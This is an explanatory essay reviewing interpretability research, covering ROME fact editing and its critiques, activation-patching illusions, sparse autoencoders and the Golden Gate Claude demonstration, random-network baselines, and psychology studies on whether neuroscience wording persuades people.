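| Model | Success on the edited prompt | Success on paraphrases | Neighboring facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL after ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
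| GPT-J after ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. A neighboring fact, such as the location of the Louvre, counts as intact if the true answer is still more probable than the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J had the same success rate on the edited prompt but left only 10.3% of neighboring facts intact.

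The near-perfect success on the edited prompt is the least informative result, because the program had searched for a value that produces that answer. The other two columns are better evidence, though they compare only two answers and don't show what the model would write. Fifteen volunteers found the edited model's text more consistent with the new fact than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

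The paper describes ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them, and warns that edited models make up plausible facts. But it says the results suggest an accurate understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

### Whether the model gives the new answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers given by three newer models. They scored each edited model in two ways.

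The usual test helps the model. At each step, it supplies the correct answer up to that point, a practice known as teacher forcing. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", whatever it wrote itself. The test also ignores anything beyond the length of the correct answer. In the realistic test, the model received instructions along with the question and wrote until it stopped by itself, and another language model judged the full answer. The results for a corrected version of ROME were:

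| Edited model | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 84.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3-8b | 98.7% | 69.1% |

The paper's headline figure is 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. It is the average of all six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, one of which scored only 1.2%. On CounterFact, ROME still succeeded in 84% to 88% of cases under the realistic test.

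Much of the drop came from what the models wrote after the correct answer. In one comparison on Llama-3-8b, the judge accepted 95.4% of ROME's answers when the researchers cut them to the right length, but 47.8% when the model's output ended on its own. One edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another gave the intended answer, "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. These are real defects, but the edit had changed the answer in both cases.

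When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success in the realistic test fell to 0.1% on all three models, and the models answered at most 2.8% of unrelated questions correctly. Meng and colleagues had said that ROME was meant for editing one fact at a time. Used that way, ROME does change what a model writes, though less reliably than the original scores suggest.

### Whether the model's knowledge changed

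Someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also change their mind about which country it is in. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such implications with about 5,000 edits, using three editing methods and five models. One edit gives the musician Prince a brother called Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then be able to:

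- name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas
- give the profession of Prince's new sibling
- name Nicholas as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- give the same answer when the question uses Prince's full name
- remember that Tyka Nelson is also Prince's sibling
- leave Prince's mother unchanged.

The methods usually changed the edited fact itself but did poorly on most of these tests. They did better on larger models. Edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors, perhaps because more facts depend on those subjects.

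Weak inference is probably part of the explanation for these failures. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, the models still made many mistakes. But this method got the best scores, so the models could work out more of the consequences when they read the fact than when an edit had inserted it.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change the model's answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that answer requires a second edit. The Berlin and Vatican examples show that some consequences follow from an edit, but they were favorable cases.

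*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) looked for facts that change when they shouldn't. It made the neighborhood test harder by putting the edited statement before each question. For the Eiffel Tower, the prompt would be something like "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in", and the model should still answer "Paris". Cohen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that editing methods often change more than the intended fact. The added sentence could also confuse an unedited model, so a fair test has to compare the edited model with the unedited one.

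ROME changes a set of the model's answers about a subject, which is more than changing one memorized sentence but much less than revising a belief about the world.

### Whether the edited layer held the fact

Meng and colleagues had also tried ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL. The edits generalized best around layer 18, in the region where causal tracing had found strong effects, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But both the editing and tracing results are averages over many facts. Edits might work best in the middle layers for every fact, even if tracing locates one fact in layer 2 and another in layer 18.

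Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and applied ROME at nine of its 28 layers. They mainly measured what share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. That share averaged 99% at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

Edits at layer 6 tended to work slightly worse for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13), although they should have worked best for those facts if tracing showed where to edit. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing also located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit.

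Scores so close to 100% may leave little variation for tracing to predict, but Hase and colleagues found much the same with paraphrase and neighborhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, and with another dataset. The high scores also undermine the storage claim, because an edit that works almost anywhere can't show where the fact was stored.

Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that a change in one layer can override information built up across several others. They still think tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, but they see this as a separate question from where to intervene. Tracing did help identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit.

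### Patching along a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an intervention can work in a layer that has no role in the answer. They studied patches that replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If a is the activation on one prompt, b the activation on the prompt to be changed, and v a direction of length 1, then:

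patched activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Consider a layer with two neurons. The first is 1 when the prompt is about the Colosseum and −1 when it is about the Eiffel Tower, but later layers ignore it. The second pushes the model towards "Rome" when it is positive, but it is 0 for both prompts. The layer therefore has no effect on either answer. Now patch from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt along v = (0.707, 0.707):

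- Colosseum: a = (1, 0), so v · a = 0.707
- Eiffel Tower: b = (−1, 0), so v · b = −0.707
- patched activation: (−1, 0) + 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, 1)

The second neuron is now 1, so the model's answer shifts towards "Rome". Patching either neuron alone, or both completely, would have left the second neuron at 0 and the answer unchanged. The direction v combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the answer, with a dormant one, which could affect the answer but normally doesn't vary. Someone who saw only the successful patch would probably conclude, mistakenly, that v represents the landmark's city.

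Large models have plenty of room for such combinations. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the task where GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John". They used optimization to search an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on new sentences. Removing the disconnected part of the direction shrank that reduction to 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

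The same search also found a direction that passed these checks in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Patching along this direction reversed the preference on average, and removing its disconnected part made little difference. The researchers recommend searching in the residual stream, because no earlier layer can bypass it, and checking any direction with other tests.

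A rank-one edit is closely related to these patches because it also adds a variable amount of one fixed direction to a layer's output. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 with interventions along a single direction. Almost all of the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. This could explain why ROME succeeds in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. It is weaker evidence about layer 18, where the edits generalized best, because they found the close match only in later layers.

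A dormant pathway is not a problem if the goal is only to make the model output "Rome", since an edit is supposed to change the model. Makelov and colleagues say the mistake is to infer from the edit's success that the layer stored the fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues defend the search method, which several of them had helped develop. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a useful direction may well have a disconnected part. Removing that part could make a genuine explanation look like an illusion.

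Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. The network copies its input to the first and third of three hidden units, while the second stays at 0, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit clearly carries the signal. If the input is 1, patching that unit from a run with input 5 changes the output to 5. After they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, the same patch changed the output to only 1.8.

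That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in ordinary patching, it gives the full 5, but so does the supposedly illusory direction in the same network, a mixture of the first two units. The check doesn't distinguish the two directions, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it, at least in this toy case.

They also question the experiments on real models. The MLP direction in the name task changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. The 46.7% reduction is in logits and can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that tasks often depend on several components, and that three with an effect of this size would reliably change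 the answer.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of an experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction would probably not work for other facts. The test is circular in the same way as testing a neuron's label on the sentences that suggested it.

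Wu and colleagues repeated the search in the name task and also found that the MLP layer contained almost no information about the names' positions, while the residual stream contained much more. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to describe a direction that works only when someone patches it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out. The result with random weights is evidence against this, because an untrained layer has no learned signals to cancel.

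### What editing can do now

ROME showed that a small change to one matrix can alter a fact across many wordings and leave most neighboring facts alone. None of the methods it was compared with could do both. Using ROME doesn't require causal tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, applied it at a software package's default layer. ROME's edits also leave a recognizable mark in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

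In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, the best method for each model succeeded on 56% to 69% of single corrections. After 1,000 corrections in a row, a form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged about 3%. One of these, GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, left unrelated answers intact but made only about 2% of the corrections. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 changes in one batch, but its success rate on Llama-3-8b was still below 30%. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests didn't include newer methods such as AlphaEdit.

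Researchers are still working on the implications of edits, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). Cohen and colleagues' results favor putting a new fact in the prompt when a model needs to reason from it.

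## Golden Gate Claude and the features of sparse autoencoders

Meng and colleagues had to choose which fact to change before they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. With sparse autoencoders, researchers instead train the autoencoder without specifying which features it should find, get thousands or millions of them, and then try to work out what each one represents. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified one of these features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and let the public chat with the modified model, which mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to most questions.

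### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes in x, the list of activations at one layer of a language model for one token. It computes a value for each feature, then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions in proportion to those values:

- value of feature i: fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)
- rebuilt activations: x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large amount of text:

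loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, scaled by λ, which encourages the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from only a few features. Multiplying by the length ‖dᵢ‖ prevents the autoencoder from evading the penalty by pairing tiny feature values with very long directions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge gives x = (3, 4). The autoencoder could use the direction (1, 0) for San Francisco and (0, 1) for bridges, which would reconstruct x exactly with values of 3 and 4 and a sparsity penalty of 7λ. It could also reconstruct x exactly with the single direction (0.6, 0.8), a value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If such sentences are common enough, training will favor this separate Golden Gate Bridge feature. But since both solutions reconstruct x equally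 well, good reconstruction can't show which concepts the model itself uses.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

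### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues began with four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose features that looked easy to interpret, and said that these four were not representative. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activating texts fitted the label. All the texts that strongly activated a feature fitted its label well. Weaker activations were less specific. The bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

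Anthropic's researchers found it harder to measure whether a feature responds to every case of its concept. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. This is better evidence than a list of top-activating English sentences, because the inputs in both tests differ from the examples that suggested the label.

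The more general claim that features are easier to interpret than neurons doesn't depend on the four hand-picked examples. Templeton and colleagues drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random, had Claude 3 Opus label them, and tested how well it could predict activations on new text from those labels. The features scored higher on average.

To test what the features do, the researchers fixed them at artificial values while the model was writing. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also set a feature for addition to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the program returns the sum. The researchers called such results "compelling evidence" that their labels matched how the model uses the features.

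Anthropic then put the bridge version online for 24 hours. When someone asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, called the demonstration "absurdly fun and weird". When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

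The company said that its ability to find and alter such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It distinguished the method from prompting and fine-tuning and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That description fits the activations better than the behavior, since the change affected most of the model's answers. The demonstration shows that this direction can make the model write about the bridge. But the feature was set to ten times its usual maximum, far outside the model's normal range, so the effect may reveal little about what the feature does at ordinary strength. People who chatted with the model also could not tell whether a written instruction to bring up the bridge would have worked as well.

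### Caveats and Casper's predictions

Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, among others, but warned that a model can represent lying without lying itself. They wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. They also said that they had no principled way to tell whether an autoencoder had found the right features, and that they had probably found only a tiny fraction of them.

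One of the researchers' own examples shows that the most active features need not be the important ones. The prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer, "Sacramento". The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, was among the ten with the largest effect but ranked 70th by activation. The researchers called this a "somewhat cherry-picked example", and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

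The researchers hadn't rigorously compared their steering with other methods either. In a few cases, they built rival directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature, and most of these directions failed to steer the model as expected. They concluded only that features may work better when examples are very scarce.

About two weeks before the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper had published ten predictions about it. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on a prediction market, reproduces them:

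| Casper's prediction, in short | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect activating inputs and judge whether they look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers pick features that look interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through the features beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| The autoencoder blocks abilities that its training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
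| Finding and fixing a harmful behavior present in its training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault absent from its training data | 5% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs without further training | 15% | No |
| Training the model to resist attacks on its features | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits instead of ones chosen for convenience | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each prediction that came true and −p points for each that didn't, where p was the probability he had assigned to it. The total was 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.74, and he concluded that the paper fell short of his expectations.

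That score is weaker evidence than it looks. Casper's probabilities add up to 3.74, so he expected about that many successes and got 3. If the ten predictions were independent, his probabilities imply a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen. Which predictions came true matters more. They were the first three, and earlier papers had already done similar things. Casper had also said beforehand that none of the three would show that autoencoders could compete with other techniques. In the paper's defense, nobody had known whether the method would work on a large commercial model, and few people outside Anthropic could have found out.

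A Manifold user posted a question on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten on a comparably strong model by late May 2025. The user invited evidence that they had, then resolved the question as "no".

### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison that the Golden Gate demonstration lacked. They worked with two of Google's Gemma 2 models and took 500 concepts from the published labels of autoencoder features for those models. The aim was to make a model work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three qualities, which they combined as follows:

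score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A fluent answer that is full of the concept but only partly follows the instruction gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A zero on any quality makes the whole score zero, so a model can't score well by talking about a bridge and ignoring the question. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

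One of the simple baselines was the difference in means, which takes a few lines of code:

steering vector = average activations on texts with the concept − average activations on texts without it

They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

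| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

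Prompting beat the autoencoder features on about 94% of concepts, counting ties as half, while the difference in means beat them on only 59%.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to bad automatic labels, which often described single words instead of broader ideas. The table supports this for detection, where the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used their examples instead of the labels to find the best feature. But the steering score didn't improve, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be poor at producing it. The detection test was also rather easy, because a language model had written the test texts and simple word counts scored 0.914.

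In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the 2025 comparison. They used labeled examples to select and name features, and their autoencoder features came close to LoRA on the same benchmark, which suggests that the earlier comparison underrated the features. However, prompting had scored well above LoRA, and needing labeled examples removes some of the appeal of a method that finds concepts without them. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior. A list of the texts that activate a feature doesn't show those connections.

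An average steering score can also hide cases where steering backfires. In one test on questions about gun rights, strengthening the steering vector steadily raised the model's average agreement, but agreement fell on a sizable share of the questions. If agreement rises by 3 points on seven questions and falls by 2 on three others, the average still rises by 1.5. Templeton and colleagues presented most of their steering results as single before-and-after examples, which can't reveal this either.

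In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from a practical test of sparse autoencoders. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier that assigns a weight to each of the model's activations, detected them very well. Classifiers that could use only a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on unfamiliar data. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

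The simpler tool worked better for this task, but researchers disagreed about how much that showed. Some argued that if autoencoders split activations into a complete set of clear concepts, one of those concepts should have been something like "harmful request", and a classifier that used it should have worked well on new data. Others replied that even a perfect set of concepts might not make a better classifier than one with access to the full activations.

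### The dead salmon and random networks

A method can perform worse than prompting and still reveal what a model has learned. Researchers can test whether it does by applying it to an untrained model.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels in the salmon whose signal seemed to track the emotional situations. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of voxels tested. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and each has a 0.1% chance of passing by accident, about 50 will pass in a brain with no activity at all. Dividing the permitted error rate by 50,000 makes even one false result unlikely.

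*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a version of BERT whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of its activations correlated, at the usual 5% significance threshold, with whether the sentence was positive. A correction like the one for the salmon removes this result, but it doesn't help when an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

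Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found such a case for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the normal version and on several versions with random weights. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, and randomized the rest. They also used each model as it was before training.

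A language model then labeled 100 features per autoencoder and used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Because the features then had no consistent words to detect, judgments based on the labels were little better than guessing.

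This control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network scrambles its input, but it tends to scramble the word "bridge" in a similar way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "bridge", and the label "the word bridge" will accurately predict when that feature is active, even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues checked how varied the features were by measuring the entropy of the tokens that activated them:

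entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first token's share of the feature's total activation, p₂ the second token's share, and so on. A feature that is active only on "bridge" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is split evenly among four tokens has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Training therefore made a difference that the automatic scores did not reflect.

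### Partly random autoencoders

Another way to run the test is to keep the trained language model and randomize part of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces three baselines that do this by fixing either the features' directions or their patterns of activity at random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On probing, where a classifier has to recognize a concept from a few features, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features changes the model's behavior as intended, the baselines scored slightly higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.72.

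The trained parts of these baselines can partly compensate for the random ones, so the baselines' scores don't prove that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing. But anyone who reports an interpretability score of 0.90 as a success should know that an autoencoder with random directions or random patterns of activity can get 0.87.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so the same study also tested autoencoders on synthetic data that combined known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. This can happen for the same reason that the directions for San Francisco and bridges can rebuild x = (3, 4) exactly even if the data came from the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Synthetic data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, so the 7% to 9% can't be applied to Claude.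 But the result does show that good reconstruction alone doesn't prove an autoencoder has found the right features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should state such alternatives explicitly and test against them, as they would in other statistical work. A random network is a stronger alternative than guessing because it has the same architecture and receives the same text. Randomizing everything except the embeddings, as Heap and colleagues did, shows how much of a finding was already present in the input. Randomizing a single block tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained copy shows when during training a feature appears. These comparisons are easy to run on a neural network, whereas brain researchers can't randomize a brain and scan it again.

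For linear probes, comparison with randomized networks removed some false findings and made many others look much smaller. The position paper still calls this comparison "a low bar". It can show that a finding would have appeared without any learning, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network.

### Evidence for learned features

In 2023, before these criticisms, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on a small one-layer language model and, as a baseline, on a copy with random weights. They found simpler features in the copy. Heap and colleagues note that the automatic scores in that study differed between the trained and random models. They saw a similar gap in their own smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The problem may therefore have been hard to see before researchers moved to larger models.

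The results could also mean that the scores are flawed and the features are sound. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and their entropy measurements suggest this is the case. In an earlier study of models trained on chess games, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained network than from a random one. Useful concepts in chess don't correspond to single symbols the way many concepts in language correspond to single words, so a random network may have less meaningful structure to pass on from its input.

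Some applications have worked too. Wu and colleagues cite a study that used autoencoder features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Each alternative it tested either did no better or did more damage to the model's other abilities. Casper's predictions mention work by Marks and colleagues, who removed an unwanted signal from a classifier without the examples fine-tuning usually needs to separate that signal from the intended one. The experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped planning to rhyme with "rabbit" also relied on closely related features.

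A high average score is weak evidence that any particular feature reflects learning, so each feature has to be tested individually. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on such tests, for reasons that have little to do with the public demonstration. A random network could easily contain a feature for the English word "Gate", but there is no reason to expect it to give similar activations to the bridge's English name, its Chinese name and a photograph of it.

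## Whether brain images and neuroscience language persuade people

Golden Gate Claude probably reached many more people than the tests of the feature behind it did. The claim that such demonstrations persuade people more than they should also needs evidence. Psychologists have tested a similar claim about neuroscience, the field that produced the dead salmon study and the dispute over circular analysis.

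Writers on the subject often conflate the claim that irrelevant neuroscience wording makes an explanation more satisfying with the claim that a picture of a brain makes an argument more credible. The effect of wording is modest but has held up in most replications. The claim about pictures rests mainly on one paper, and larger studies have found little or no effect.

### Irrelevant neuroscience wording

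In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One was the curse of knowledge, in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans that pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why people overestimate.

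Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Novices (81), students on a cognitive neuroscience course (22) and experts (48) all preferred good explanations to bad ones. Novices and students rated the bad explanations higher when they included the irrelevant neuroscience. Experts did not, and they liked the good explanations less when they included the neuroscience.

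Psychologists use the term "seductive allure effect" for people's preference for explanations that contain irrelevant neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) lists it among several similar errors, including preferences for explanations that are longer, name more causes, or add an empty label for the phenomenon.

The original study couldn't show that the neuroscience itself was responsible. As Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, point out, the extra words made the explanations longer. They also changed the sentence structure, which may have made the circular reasoning harder to notice. In four experiments with 385 college students, these researchers put the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end and compared it with other irrelevant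 additions:

| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in rating (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscience sentence or no addition | 0.88 |
| 1 | Neuroscience sentence with or without a brain image | 0.05 |
| 2 | Neuroscience sentence or no addition | 0.48 |
| 2 | Social science sentence or no addition | 0.18 |
| 3 | Neuroscience or another natural science | 0.33 |
| 4 | Neuroscience or another natural science, at a second university | 0.36 |

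The differences for the brain image and the social science sentence were not statistically significant. In the first experiment, the neuroscience sentence raised ratings by more than the 0.70 points that separated good explanations from circular ones. But some of the supposedly irrelevant sentences may have explained a little. One sentence, in an explanation of a finding about attention, mentioned brain areas that earlier research had linked to attention. The researchers removed such phrases before the second experiment, which may be one reason the effect fell to 0.48.

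*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations were more satisfying, but so were explanations with neuroscience. Jargon seems to matter less, since a plain mention of brain scans worked as well as a technical term such as "fMRI".

Other sciences may have the same effect when they describe the smaller parts or more basic processes behind what is being explained. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* notes that earlier studies had looked only at neuroscience in explanations of psychology. Hopkins and colleagues (2016) then found that, in several sciences, people preferred explanations with irrelevant information of this reductive kind. An example would be a fact about molecules in an explanation of how a plant grows.

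This seems to conflict with the last two rows of the table, where neuroscience did better than genetics, physics and other natural sciences. But those sciences are further removed from psychology, and some of the sentences didn't sound like causes. One described the mathematics behind a video that participants had watched, while the matching neuroscience sentence said that motion-processing areas of the brain became active. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues checked that students thought the two kinds of sentence equally suitable for a textbook, but the students judged each sentence by itself, so the check can't show whether it seemed relevant to the finding.

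### How large the wording effect is

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the wording study five times with bad explanations. Combined with the original data, their results showed an average increase of 0.40 points on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57).

Väth and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they ran the curse-of-knowledge example as a classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen from 2008 to 2022. Each student rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Someone who had used only this example would have concluded that neuroscience makes people rate explanations lower. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern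 became stable only after about 400 ratings.

They therefore ran an online study with all 18 findings and 430 people, whose education ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. People with less expertise gave higher ratings to explanations that included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Ratings differed about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so a researcher who chose only a few findings could have reached quite different conclusions.

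Expertise helped less with judging the explanations themselves. More expert participants were not significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones, though the study included only 84 people with a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so it could have missed a moderate advantage. Some experts gave mere restatements two or three points out of a maximum of three, so someone can learn to ignore irrelevant brain scans and still accept restatements as explanations.

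Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants, covering both wording and images. Because the experiments used different scales, they expressed each result in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is:

g = (average rating with neuroscience − average rating without) / standard deviation of the ratings

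The average effect was 0.25. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The true average may be lower, because the researchers found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. They also estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular kind of text or picture.

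### Pictures of brains

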